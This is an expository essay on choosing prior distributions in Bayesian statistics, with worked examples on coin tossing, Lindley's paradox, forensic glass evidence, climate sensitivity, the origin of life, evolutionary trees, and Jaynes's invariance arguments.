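The figure of 10/11 depends on the assumption that sequences with the same number of heads are equally probable. Ten heads has probability 1/11. Nine heads followed by a tail has a tenth of that probability, because the tail could have come in any of ten places, so the ratio between the two is 10 to 1.

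If all sequences are equally probable, earlier tosses don't affect the next one's probability, just as earlier draws made no difference for Keynes's urn when all of its constitutions were equally probable. The probability of heads on the next toss stays at 1/2 after nine heads, or after any number in a longer series. Someone ignorant of the coin should want to learn from the tosses, but this prior makes that impossible.

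A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows what the prior assumes. Suppose a person thinks that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, however long the series goes on. Then, as Bernardo (1998) explains in *Bayesian Reference Analysis*, the person's probability for any particular sequence with h heads and t tails must equal the average of θ^h × (1 − θ)^t over some distribution for θ. We can find that distribution for someone who treats all sequences as equally probable:

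1. One head has probability 1/2, so the average of θ is 1/2.
2. Two heads have probability 1/4, so the average of θ² is 1/4.
3. The variance of θ is the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ, which is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

A variance of zero means that θ is certainly 1/2, so being uniform over sequences is the same as being certain that the coin is fair. This prior is at the opposite end of Zhu and Lu's family from the Haldane prior. As c grows without limit, Beta(c, c) narrows to a single point at 1/2, and no data can move it.

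This certainty produces a very precise forecast for a long series. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads lies between 450 and 550 with probability above 99.8%. Under Bayes's uniform prior, the same range has probability 101/1,001, or about 10%.

*Statistical evidence and belief functions* makes the related complaint that equal probabilities for heads and tails do not distinguish ignorance from the assumption that the coin is fair. This complaint always applies to a uniform prior over sequences of tosses, but not to a uniform prior for θ when there are several tosses.

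### Four priors and three sets of data

How much do these choices matter after some tosses? After h heads in n tosses, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a posterior mean for θ, and so a probability of heads on the next toss, of

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

The prior affects this number as if the person had already seen a heads and b tails. In Zhu and Lu's terms, the uniform prior adds two imaginary tosses, a head and a tail. The Jeffreys prior for the coin, Beta(1/2, 1/2), comes from a rule designed to give the same answer in every parametrisation, and it adds half a head and half a tail. Beta(2, 1), the prior of the person who is uniform about the chance of two heads, adds two heads and a tail. The Haldane prior adds no tosses.

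| Prior | Uniform for | 3 heads in 3 | 0 heads in 10 | 300 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | θ | 0.800 | 0.083 | 0.3004 |
| Beta(2, 1) | θ² | 0.833 | 0.154 | 0.3011 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | the angle whose sine is √θ | 0.875 | 0.045 | 0.3002 |
| Haldane | log-odds | 1 (limit only) | 0 (limit only) | 0.3000 |

"Limit only" means that the posterior is still improper, so the entry is the value that Beta(c, c) approaches as c shrinks to zero.

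With a thousand tosses, the choice of prior hardly matters. The four posterior means differ by at most 0.0011, while the posterior standard deviation is about 0.014. With ten tosses and no heads, the posterior mean under Beta(2, 1) is more than three times the mean under Beta(1/2, 1/2). Suppose that "heads" means that a pump fails, and an engineer will install the pump only if its probability of failing next time is below 10%. After ten trials without a failure, the engineer would install it if her prior was uniform on the chance of one failure (8.3%), but not if it was uniform on the chance of two failures in a row (15.4%).

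The Haldane answers for the small samples are hard to accept, because three heads in three tosses is no reason to be certain of a fourth, and ten trials without a failure don't show that a pump can never fail. Yet by Zhu and Lu's measure, a prior very close to Haldane's is the least influential in the Beta(c, c) family, because it keeps the posterior mean as near as possible to the observed fraction of heads. So a prior can have little influence on an estimate and still express an extreme opinion about the coin.

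Zhu and Lu offer their measure as a classroom demonstration, not as the right standard, and note that it depends on using the posterior mean. The ranking changes if we summarise the posterior by its highest point instead. Under the uniform prior, that point is exactly h/n, so by that measure the uniform prior has no influence. For the mean of normally distributed data with a known variance, a nearly flat prior does best on their test, which agrees with Bernardo's exception for location parameters. Where the choice of prior is fairly arbitrary, they recommend reporting the estimates under several priors.

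The "Uniform for" column could be extended to every prior that has a density. Take Beta(50, 50), the fairly firm belief that a coin is close to fair. For each value of θ, let y be the prior probability that the chance of heads is below that value. As θ goes from 0 to 1, so does y. The probability that y is below 0.3 is 0.3, and the same holds for every other value between 0 and 1, so y is uniform. If someone says "I used a uniform prior", we therefore can't rule out any of these priors until they name the parameter. Most people would reject y as contrived, and a defender of the uniform prior has to explain why θ is better.

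### Is the chance of heads the natural parameter?

One possible defence is that the chance of heads, θ, is the natural way to describe a coin, and that its square and its log-odds are artificial. The strongest support for this comes from de Finetti's theorem. As Bernardo explains, a belief about θ is a belief about how often heads would come up in a very long series of future tosses, so θ has a meaning outside the mathematics. Tokdar, in *Choosing a Prior Distribution*, similarly distinguishes tangible beliefs about interpretable quantities, such as the proportion of students who support a university policy, from beliefs about parameters that are only part of the formal model, which are really beliefs about the data.

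However, θ² is also a long-run frequency. If we toss the coin in pairs, it is how often both tosses come up heads. Bayes's argument therefore applies to it as well. If we know nothing about the event "both tosses are heads", each number of successes in ten pairs, from 0 to 10, gets a probability of 1/11, which requires θ² to be uniform. But ten successes in ten pairs means twenty heads in a row, and under a uniform prior for θ that has a probability of 1/21, not 1/11.

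A defender can answer that the single toss is more basic because a pair is made of two tosses. This is fairly convincing for a coin, but other problems have no such obvious unit. Suppose a fraction q of the copies of a gene in a population are of a recessive variant, which causes a condition only in people who inherit two copies. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a fraction q² of the population has the condition. A laboratory that counts copies of the gene would put the uniform prior on q, while a doctor who counts patients would put it on q². The laboratory would then give the next person a probability of 1/3 of having the condition, and the doctor would give 1/2.

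The appeal to naturalness can also decide the result of an analysis by accident. Suppose physicists search for a rare type of event and find none. Let r be the expected number of events in a search of that length, so that the probability of finding none is e^(−r). With a uniform prior on r, the posterior density is e^(−r), and the physicists can be 95% sure that r is below 3.0. With a uniform prior on log r, the density is proportional to e^(−r)/r, whose area near zero is infinite. The upper limit then shrinks to zero, as if finding no events had shown that none ever occur. People usually report such results as rates, which may be why the rate feels like the natural parameter. But in the standard statistical theory of models for yes-or-no data, "natural parameter" is the technical name for the log-odds, and a uniform prior on the log-odds is the Haldane prior.

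In larger models, it is often unclear which parameter is the natural one. The British statistician Dennis Lindley, commenting on Bernardo's dialogue, objected that statisticians who use automatic priors treat θ as a Greek letter instead of thinking about the real quantity it stands for, and so give the same prior to the sex of babies and the fall of coins. Bernardo replied that parameters with a real-world meaning are the exception, and asked what physical meaning the many parameters in a complex hierarchical model could have. If he is right, the defence is unavailable for most of the parameters on which people put flat priors. On Lindley's view, an analyst who knows what θ stands for should use that knowledge, and will seldom end up with a uniform prior.

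Tokdar's advice to treat beliefs about a formal parameter as beliefs about data is useful, but it doesn't restore neutrality either, because the data can also be described in more than one way, as we saw with the number of heads and the sequence of tosses.

Even if everyone agreed that θ was the right parameter, they would still need a reason to give equal probability to equal ranges of it. A uniform prior gives θ a 2% probability of lying between 0.49 and 0.51. That is far too low for an ordinary coin, and though it may be reasonable for a visibly bent one, that is only because of what we know about bent coins.

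## Third check: ask whether the data will outweigh the prior

After a thousand tosses, four quite different priors for the coin gave almost the same answer. It often works, then, to use a uniform prior without worrying about what it implies and rely on the data to correct it. One can check whether this works in a given case by computing the posterior under two or three priors that other people with the same evidence could have chosen. If the answers differ by much less than the remaining uncertainty and lead to the same decision, the choice of prior doesn't matter.

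### Why the prior usually fades

Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum. For independent observations, the log of the posterior density is the log of the prior density, plus one log-likelihood for each observation, plus a constant. The prior contributes one term however many observations there are.

Changing the prior moves the centre of the posterior by roughly the difference in slope between the two log-priors, multiplied by the posterior variance. This shift shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the posterior standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift becomes small compared with the remaining uncertainty. For the 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, suppose Beta(2, 1) replaces the uniform prior. The log of the new prior has a slope of 1/θ, or about 3.3, and the posterior variance is 0.00021, so the centre moves by about 0.0007, a twentieth of the standard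 deviation.

The general result is the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the value that makes the data most probable, whose width depends on the data, not the prior. So two people who start with different priors end up giving nearly the same probability to every range of values. Laplace already had the idea, and *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) credits Joseph Doob with the first rigorous proof, in 1949.

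For the theorem to hold, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) requires a prior density that is continuous and positive around the true value. A uniform prior from 0 to 10 does not meet this condition if the true value is 11, because no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. The true value must also lie inside the range of possible values, not on its edge. The likelihood must be smooth, and the data must be able to distinguish the true value from the others, so that the posterior concentrates around it.

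The number of parameters matters too. According to *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024), recent versions of the theorem allow the number of parameters to grow, provided that the sample size is much larger than the square of the number of parameters. A model with 100 parameters would then need far more than 10,000 observations.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem describes a limit and doesn't establish whether a particular sample is large enough. In a simulation in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013), the normal approximation became good somewhere between several hundred and several thousand observations, far more than the engineer's ten pump trials.

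### Rare events and flat likelihoods

For a rare event, whether the data outweigh the prior depends much more on the number of occurrences than on the number of trials. Suppose the engineer runs 10,000 trials without a failure. The probability of a failure next time is about 1 in 10,000 under the uniform prior, 2 in 10,000 under Beta(2, 1), and 0.5 in 10,000 under Beta(1/2, 1/2). The highest figure is four times the lowest, and that ratio would be the same after ten million trials without a failure. If the 10,000 trials had included 100 failures, the three figures would have been within 1.5% of one another.

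Data can also fail to distinguish some values from others. If a thermometer stops at 50 degrees and an oven always sends it to the top of the scale, the readings rule out 20 degrees but are equally probable at 60 degrees and 600 degrees. Above 50 degrees the likelihood is flat, so the posterior there has the same shape as the prior, and a thousand more readings would not change it.

### Comparing "exactly zero" with a uniform alternative

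The theorem is about estimation, where a single prior density covers every value of the unknown. Scientists also compare hypotheses, such as "this drug has exactly no effect" and "this drug has some effect". They often use the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor. The data have a definite probability under "some effect" only after someone gives that hypothesis its own prior over the possible effect sizes.

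Suppose an experiment estimates a mean at 2.5 standard errors above zero, and the estimate's errors are normally distributed. The standard error is the typical size of those errors. If the true mean is exactly zero, the probability density of this result is e^(−3.125)/√(2π), or about 0.0175 per standard error.

For the alternative, let the mean be uniform between −W and W standard errors. The density of the result is then the average height of the same bell curve over that range. As long as the range comfortably includes the estimate, this is about 1/(2W), because the area under the curve is 1 and the range is 2W wide. Therefore:

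Bayes factor for "exactly zero" = 0.0175 × 2W

| Half-width W, in standard errors | Density under the uniform prior | Bayes factor for "exactly zero" | Posterior for zero, from a prior of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 35 | 0.97 |

The data are the same in every row, yet widening the prior to be on the safe side turns mild evidence against zero into strong evidence for it. If the mean is not zero, all three priors give the same posterior for its size, a normal distribution around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The width cancels in this estimate because a wider prior lowers the density of every value equally. It still affects the comparison with "exactly zero", which has no width, because a wider prior lowers the probability of the data only under the alternative.

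W can also grow with the sample size while the prior stays fixed. Suppose the prior's half-width equals the standard deviation of a single observation. The standard error of an average of n observations is smaller by a factor of √n, so W is 10 for a hundred observations, 100 for ten thousand and 1,000 for a million. If each of these experiments produced an estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero, an ordinary significance test would reject zero in all three, since an error at least that large in either direction has a probability of 1.2%. But the Bayes factor in favour of zero would rise from 0.35 with a hundred observations to 35 with a million.

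This conflict is known as *Lindley's paradox*, after a 1957 paper by Dennis Lindley, though Harold Jeffreys had described it in 1939. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) points out that the same formula describes the effect of a growing sample and of a widening prior. It also supports banning improper priors in tests of this kind. If W is infinite, so is the Bayes factor, and the test favors zero whatever the data are.

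*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) replies that the paradox depends on the estimate staying a fixed number of standard errors from zero as the sample grows, which becomes vanishingly improbable if the true mean is not zero. Suppose the true mean is a quarter of the standard deviation of one observation. The estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors from zero after a hundred observations but about 25 after ten thousand, and the Bayes factor for zero will then be less than 10⁻¹³⁰. If the true mean is zero, support for zero should grow with the sample.

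This is a good answer to the worry that more data will lead to the wrong hypothesis. But the prior still matters, because making it ten times wider multiplies the Bayes factor by ten at any sample size. Likewise, the odds of the two people who disagreed about Sirius differed by a factor of two after every signal.

One way out is to stop giving zero special status. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions replacing the single point with an interval, so that one prior can cover both hypotheses. In the example, the posterior probability that the mean is within a tenth of a standard error of zero is then about 0.35% for all three widths. This suits someone who wants to know whether an effect is negligible, but not a physicist who thinks there is a real chance that a particle does not exist. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013)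 reports that spreading zero over a narrow interval makes no material difference if that interval keeps its own prior of 1/2.

Another proposal is a prior that is uniform on the logarithm of the effect's size, between two limits. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) shows that, for an estimate a fixed number of standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor then stays constant as the sample grows, until the estimated effect falls below the prior's lower limit. Someone still has to choose the limits. The data do, however, limit how strongly any prior can favor a nonzero effect. With an estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor against zero can't exceed e^(3.125), or about 23, and it reaches 23 only if the alternative puts all its probability on the observed value.

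### Shafer and the broken window

Shafer (1982) argued in *Lindley's Paradox* that the trouble comes from treating a wide prior as evidence. A uniform prior with a half-width of 10 standard errors gives a probability of 0.2 to values within two standard errors of the estimate, while one with a half-width of 1,000 gives them 0.002. In the Bayesian calculation, that low probability counts against those values and is weighed against the measurement. But if someone chose a wide prior because they knew little, then the less they knew, the stronger their supposed evidence against those values.

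In Shafer's example, a burglar breaks a window, and the police find a fragment of glass on a suspect's clothes. Glass varies in its refractive index, a measure of how strongly it bends light. The window's index is 1.518458, which Shafer treats as exact. The fragment's measured index is 1.518472, with a standard error of 0.0000219, so the two differ by only 0.64 standard errors. If the fragment came from the window, the probability density of this measurement is about 14,850.

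If it came from somewhere else, the density depends on how common such glass is. British fire brigades collected 939 pieces of broken window glass in 1968 and 1969, and about 3% of them had an index between 1.518 and 1.519. That is a density of 30, so the Bayes factor for the window is 14,850/30, or about 500.

The measurement fits the window well, so these numbers are not paradoxical. But if the difference were three standard errors, the density under "same window" would fall to about 202. The Bayes factor would still favour the window by nearly 7 to 1, although a measurement error that large has a probability of only 0.3%. Shafer imagined an expert explaining a result like this in court. The expert would have to concede that the two indices can be the same only if the measurements went extraordinarily wrong, and then argue that it would be an even greater coincidence for a stray fragment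 to come so close.

Shafer also doubted that the histogram could support such precise reasoning, because glass on someone's clothes need not be window glass. In another survey, of 551 fragments found in 100 men's suits at a dry cleaner's, more than 10% had a refractive index between 1.518 and 1.519, which would cut the Bayes factor from 500 to less than 150. Even that survey is shaky, because 166 of the fragments came from a single suit.

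The calculation also needs the distribution to be flat down to the fifth decimal place. Only about 28 of the fire brigades' pieces fell in the whole interval, far too few to show this. Manufacturers hold the index of their glass very steady, so the true distribution may well have spikes. But someone who suspects spikes without knowing where they are will average over the possible positions and get a flat density again.

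Lindley replied that only the probability matters, not whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. What Keynes called the weight of the evidence makes no difference to a bet on one draw from an urn, though it can matter for a bet on two draws. Lindley had also advised checking the assumptions whenever the data are improbable under both hypotheses.

Lindley is right that anyone who really believes the flat density must accept the odds that follow from it. But this doesn't help an analyst who chose a flat density because they had no idea what else to do. In a test, the width of the prior has to come from knowledge about how large the effect could be if it exists.

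### Climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity*, S, is the eventual warming in degrees Celsius from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Scientists can also describe the same property of the climate by the *feedback*, the extra heat that the planet radiates to space for each degree of warming. S is about 3.7 divided by the feedback in watts per square metre per degree.

Before any data, a uniform prior on the sensitivity S between 1 and 10 degrees gives a probability of 5.5/9, or 0.61, that S is above 4.5 degrees. A uniform prior on 1/S over the same range gives a probability of (1/4.5 − 1/10)/(1 − 1/10), or 0.14.

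These differences remain after the data are taken into account because observations tend to constrain the feedback more directly than S. Suppose observations put the feedback at 2.3 with a standard error of 0.7. Sensitivities of 10 and 50 degrees correspond to feedbacks of 0.37 and 0.07, which are less than half a standard error apart. The likelihood is therefore nearly flat at high sensitivities, like the readings of the thermometer at the top of its scale.

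| Uniform prior on | Prior for S above 6 | Posterior for S above 6 | 95% upper limit for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, from 0 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 7 |
| S, from 0 to 20 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 12 |
| S, from 0 to 50 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 34 |
| Feedback, from 0 to 10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3.2 |

Extending the range here raises the upper limit from 7 degrees to 34, even though a wider range looks more open-minded. If the range had no upper bound, the posterior would be improper.

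In 2005 the climate scientist David Frame and colleagues used a simple model of the planet's heat balance to study the effect of the prior. The model had two unknowns, the sensitivity and the rate at which heat mixes into the ocean. The data were the twentieth-century warming due to greenhouse gases and the ratio of ocean heat gain to surface warming. Frame's team recommended a uniform prior on whichever quantity the study set out to estimate. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, their 5–95% range extended to 11.6 degrees. In a 2014 correction to *Constraining climate forecasts*, Frame, Booth and colleagues raised this to 14.5 degrees after finding errors in the likelihoods, but said their central conclusion about the importance of prior assumptions still stood.

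Even critics accepted that conclusion. In his blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006), the climate scientist James Annan praised the demonstration that different, apparently natural ways of describing ignorance can lead to very different results when the evidence is weak. But he rejected the recommendation. In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, a preprint of an argument they published in 2011, Annan and Hargreaves showed that following it leads to contradictory bets. Suppose someone measures a quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. With a uniform prior on X, the probability that X exceeds 3 is 2.3%. With a uniform prior on X⁴, the probability of the same event, that X⁴ exceeds 81, is 7.8%. Like the person who switched between two lists for Sirius, someone who acts on both figures will accept a pair of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

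Annan and Hargreaves also objected that a uniform prior from 0 to 20 degrees makes it 70% probable that sensitivity exceeds 6 degrees, which they doubted any climate scientist had ever believed. They combined two other priors with satellite measurements of the Earth's radiation. A prior based on a survey of experts gave a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 3.6 degrees. A second prior, whose tails they deliberately exaggerated to put 15% of the probability above 6 degrees, gave a range of 1.3 to 4.2. They checked that this second prior did not rule out high values in advance. If the data had pointed to a sensitivity of about 9 degrees, the range would have been 6.4 to 14.3.

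In *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, a blog post, Lewis (2014), a critic of high estimates, shows how much the choice of prior changed one estimate. The original analysis of the satellite data was equivalent to using a nearly uniform prior on the feedback, and gave a median sensitivity of 1.5 or 1.6 degrees with a 95% limit of about 3.5. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change restated the result with a uniform prior on sensitivity. This raised the median to 2.4 degrees and the limit to 14.2 from the same data.

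The lower figures have not proved neutral, though. By 2020, assessments that combined the physics of feedbacks, the historical record and evidence from past climates gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 degrees. Values below 2 were hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence. The top of that range is well below what the uniform priors on sensitivity had allowed, but the medians of 1.5 and 1.6 now look too low, and Annan and Hargreaves's upper limit of about 4 looks too confident. Combining several independent kinds of evidence narrowed the range more convincingly than any choice of prior could.

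### The origin of life

Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable, and people often take this as evidence that life arises easily. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) tested this argument with a simple model in which life arises on an Earth-like planet at a constant rate of λ per billion years.

They had to allow for a selection effect. Intelligent life took billions of years to evolve, so if life had started late, nobody would be here yet to ask about it. Let t₁ be the time within which life did arise, and t₂ the longest it could have taken for us to exist by now. The likelihood is the probability that life arises within t₁, given that it arises within t₂:

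(1 − e^(−λt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λt₂))

If λ is very large, this is close to 1. If λ is very small, it levels off at t₁/t₂, because a rare event is equally likely to happen at any time in the period. The data therefore cannot distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a trillion. The early start can favour "very fast" over "very slow" by at most a factor of t₂/t₁, which is 15 if t₁ is 0.2 billion years and t₂ is 3 billion, but only 1.1 under the paper's most cautious assumptions.

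Spiegel and Turner tried three priors, with rates of up to 1,000 per billion years. These are their results for the more optimistic dates:

| Uniform prior on | Prior for a rate below 1 | Posterior for a rate below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The rate, λ | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| The logarithm of λ | 50% | 12% |
| The average waiting time, 1/λ | 99.9% | over 99% |

The first and third priors settle the answer before anyone looks at the Earth. Spiegel and Turner preferred the logarithmic prior, but it needs a lowest possible rate, which they set at 0.001 in the table. If we lower it to 10⁻¹¹, or about one origin of life per galaxy, their formula gives a posterior probability of roughly a quarter that the rate is below 1. They also explained why Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had earlier concluded that life is common. The earlier analysis implicitly used a uniform prior on the probability that life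 arises within a billion years, and most of the conclusion came from that prior.

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) tried to avoid relying on the prior. He treated the time that intelligence takes to evolve as a second unknown, and compared two extremes, "life arises very fast" and "life arises very slowly". If T is the total time the Earth can support complex life and t is the time before the first evidence of life, the Bayes factor for "fast" is at least T/(2t) when t is short. With T at 5.3 billion years and t at 0.304 billion, this comes to 8.7. A related formula gave only 2.8 for the evidence from fossil microbes, which is later but less disputed.

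Kipping (2025) repeated the calculation in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, after a new study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. The Bayes factor rose to 13, above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. Kipping warned that the new date may be wrong, and that even if life arises quickly on planets like the early Earth, such planets may be rare.

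The Bayes factor between the two extremes is the same for everyone because it involves no prior on λ. For the same reason, it does not give the probability of the fast origin. Someone who starts with even odds ends at 93%, and someone who starts at 100 to 1 against ends at about 12%. Even odds between "fast" and "slow" would be another uniform prior, on a list of two that leaves out every rate in between.

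The likelihood is also in dispute. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that the existence of life on Earth is old evidence, so we should evaluate its probability as of a time before life arose. On this view, the selection effect disappears and the evidence for a fast origin is strong. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep the selection effect and conclude that early life doesn't rule out very low rates of abiogenesis. Their likelihood also includes a factor for the existence of any observers at all. This sets an evidence-based lower limit by excluding rates so low that observers would be unlikely to exist anywhere. But if there are many habitable planets, the limit is low enough to leave an enormous range of rates over which the likelihood is nearly flat.

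Discovering that life arose independently on Mars could end the dependence on the prior. Spiegel and Turner point out that we would not have needed that life in order to exist. The likelihood would therefore include the probability that life arises on Mars, which falls to zero as λ does. One such discovery would tell us more about λ than a much better date for the first life on Earth.

### Evolutionary trees

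Biologists who use Bayesian methods to infer how species are related often start by giving every possible tree the same probability. A *rooted tree* shows how lineages split from a common ancestor. Five species have 105 possible rooted trees if every split is into two, so each tree gets a prior of 1/105.

The biologist is usually more interested in a *clade*, a group that consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. If we treat species A and B as one unit, there are four units, which can form 15 trees, so the probability that A and B form a clade is 15/105, or 1/7. For A, B and C, there are 3 ways to arrange the species within the clade and 3 trees that join the trio to the other two species, so the probability is 9/105, or 3/35. A prior that is uniform over trees therefore makes a given pair 1.67 times as likely to form a clade as a given trio.

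Kurt Pickett and Christopher Randle pointed this out in 2005. The difference grows quickly with the number of species. With twenty species, a given pair has a 1 in 37 probability of being a clade, and a given group of ten has a probability of about 1 in 360,000. Part of this difference is reasonable, because there are far more groups of ten than pairs, and few of those larger groups can be clades.

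We also can't fix the problem by making all clades equally probable. Leaving out single species and the whole set, each tree of five species contains exactly three clades out of 25 possible groups, so each group would need a probability of 3/25. The probabilities of the ten possible trios would then add up to 1.2, so a tree would contain 1.2 trios on average. But a tree can contain at most one, because any two trios from five species partly overlap, and clades in a tree never do. Steel and Pickett published a general proof in 2006 that clades can't all be made equally probable.

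A prior that is uniform over histories gives different numbers again. If we distinguish trees by the order in time of all their splits, five species have 180 possible histories. Making these equally likely gives a pair a probability of 1/6 and a trio 1/12. We get the same distribution if we assume that every living species is equally likely to be the next to split.

Matthew Brandley and colleagues replied to Pickett and Randle that unequal priors on clades are not a serious problem in practice. They are surely right about groups with strong genetic evidence, because a Bayes factor in the thousands would overwhelm the difference between a prior of 1/7 and one of 3/35. But biologists argue mostly about groups with weaker support. Suppose the DNA multiplies the odds of a pair by ten in one study and the odds of a trio by ten in another. The pair then has a posterior probability of 0.63 and the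 trio 0.48. A biologist who reports only clades that are more probable than not would report the pair and leave out the trio, even though the evidence for each is equally strong.

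## Choosing a prior from symmetry or from the experiment: Jaynes and Jeffreys

A biologist can assign equal probability to every tree or to every history, and an astronomer can list two hypotheses about Sirius or three. Each of these priors is uniform on something, so we can't choose between them by requiring uniformity. Two well-known rules are meant to give a prior that doesn't depend on how someone describes the problem. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes based the prior on symmetries in the problem, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys based it on how sensitive the planned experiment is to the unknown.

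### Changes that leave the problem the same

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from a requirement that is hard to dispute. If we know exactly as much about one problem as about another, we should use the same prior for both. He applied this by listing the changes of description that leave us knowing exactly as much about the new problem as we did about the old one, working out how each change affects a prior, and solving for the prior that none of them alters. The list is called a *transformation group* if doing one change after another always gives a change on the list, and every change can be undone.

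If we know only that a die has six faces, the changes are the ways of renumbering them, and the only prior that stays the same under all of them gives each face 1/6. The principle of indifference gives the same result, but Jaynes thought it safer to be indifferent between problems than between events, because indifference between events relies on intuition about which events are alike.

Jaynes illustrated this with a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. What is the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/3 if the chord's ends are uniform around the circumference, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc. Jaynes noticed that the question doesn't give the exact position of the circle. If someone throws long straws at a circle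 on the floor, moving the circle slightly should not change the distribution of chords, and only the distribution that gives 1/2 meets this condition. He later reported that an experiment agreed with this answer. Thrown straws have a real physical symmetry, though, so the example doesn't show how the method works when all we have is ignorance.

### Wine and water

A glass contains a mixture of wine and water. We know only that the ratio of water to wine, x, lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is 1/x, which also lies between 1/2 and 2. How probable is it that the glass contains no more water than wine?

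If x is uniform, the answer is the share of the range below 1, which is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. If 1/x is uniform, the same event requires 1/x to be at least 1, which has probability 1/1.5, or 2/3.

Norton chose these limits to make the problem symmetric, so that swapping the names of the liquids changes nothing. In the original version, by the mathematician Richard von Mises, the ratio lay between 1 and 2, so the swap changed the range. With Norton's limits, any reason for assigning a uniform prior to the first ratio is an equally good reason for assigning one to the second, and we can't do both.

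Jaynes's method requires a prior that stays the same when we swap the liquids. By the change-of-variable rule, a density p for x becomes a density p(1/y)/y² for y = 1/x. The two must be the same function, so

p(1/y) = y² × p(y)

A uniform density fails this condition, but a density proportional to 1/x satisfies it, since both sides are then proportional to y. The area under 1/x from 1/2 to 2 is log 4, and the area from 1/2 to 1 is log 2, so the probability of "no more water than wine" is 1/2.

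However, the swap does not determine the whole prior. As Norton notes, we can choose almost any curve for x between 1 and 2, and the condition then fixes the rest. For example, a uniform prior on the fraction of the glass that is water, which runs from 1/3 to 2/3, also treats the liquids alike and gives 1/2. If the ratio could instead be anything from 1/100 to 100, both priors would still give 1/2, but they would disagree about other probabilities. The prior proportional to 1/x would give a probability of 25% that there is at least ten times as much water as wine, while the uniform prior on the fraction would give about 8%.

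### An unknown scale

Jaynes could get a unique prior when the list of changes was longer. Suppose clicks arrive at random at an unknown rate, and two observers, Mr X and Mr X′, time them with watches that run at different speeds. Mr X measures the rate as λ and Mr X′ measures it as λ′ = qλ, where q depends on the watches. Call their priors f and g.

1. The two priors describe the same clicks, so f(λ) × |dλ| = g(λ′) × |dλ′|, which gives f(λ) = q × g(qλ).
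2. According to Jaynes, both observers are completely ignorant of the time scale, so they are in the same state of knowledge and must use the same function. Therefore f(λ) = q × f(qλ).
3. This must hold for every positive q. Setting λ = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q.

The prior is therefore proportional to 1/λ, which is uniform on the logarithm of the rate. Between 0.01 and 100 clicks per minute, it gives a quarter of the probability to each factor of ten, while a uniform prior on the rate gives 90% to the range from 10 to 100. Jaynes used similar arguments for a *scale parameter*, such as the typical size of a ruler's error, which stretches the distribution of the data. A location parameter shifts the distribution instead, and the prior that is unchanged by every shift is uniform.

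Norton objects to the second step. If one observer counts clicks per second and the other counts clicks per minute, both know that the second number will be sixty times the first. That statement becomes false if we exchange the observers, whereas every statement about the glass remains true if we exchange wine and water. The observers are therefore not in the same state of knowledge. Norton accepts that the difference may seem too small to matter, but if we ignore it, the argument depends on a judgement of plausibility rather than an exact symmetry.

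In practice the difference can be large, because people know what a second is. Someone who times a heartbeat in seconds already expects a number near 1. Jaynes conceded part of this. He wrote that changing the scale from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy does not turn any earthly problem into an equivalent one, so the prior applies only within the range that expresses our ignorance. Somebody must then choose the ends of that range, and the choice of the lower end can determine the answer, as with the rate at which life arises.

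Jaynes also required f and g to be equal, although the observers would agree if f and g were only proportional. The 1/λ prior is improper over all positive rates, and multiplying an improper density by a constant does not change the posterior. A flat density over all positive rates stays flat in every unit, so observers who both used it would also agree about the clicks, but Jaynes's requirement of equality excludes it.

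### The coin, and symmetries that conflict

For the coin, Jaynes imagined a large population whose members have read conflicting reports and hold every sort of opinion about the probability of success, θ. All of them then receive one more piece of evidence, which is a times as probable if the next trial will succeed as if it will fail. This multiplies each person's odds by a, so their log-odds shift by log a. Jaynes called the population completely ignorant if the shift leaves the overall distribution of opinion unchanged. The distribution of log-odds must then be flat, which gives the Haldane prior. Jaeger's *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors* later justified Haldane's prior by a different invariance argument, for trials with any finite number of outcomes.

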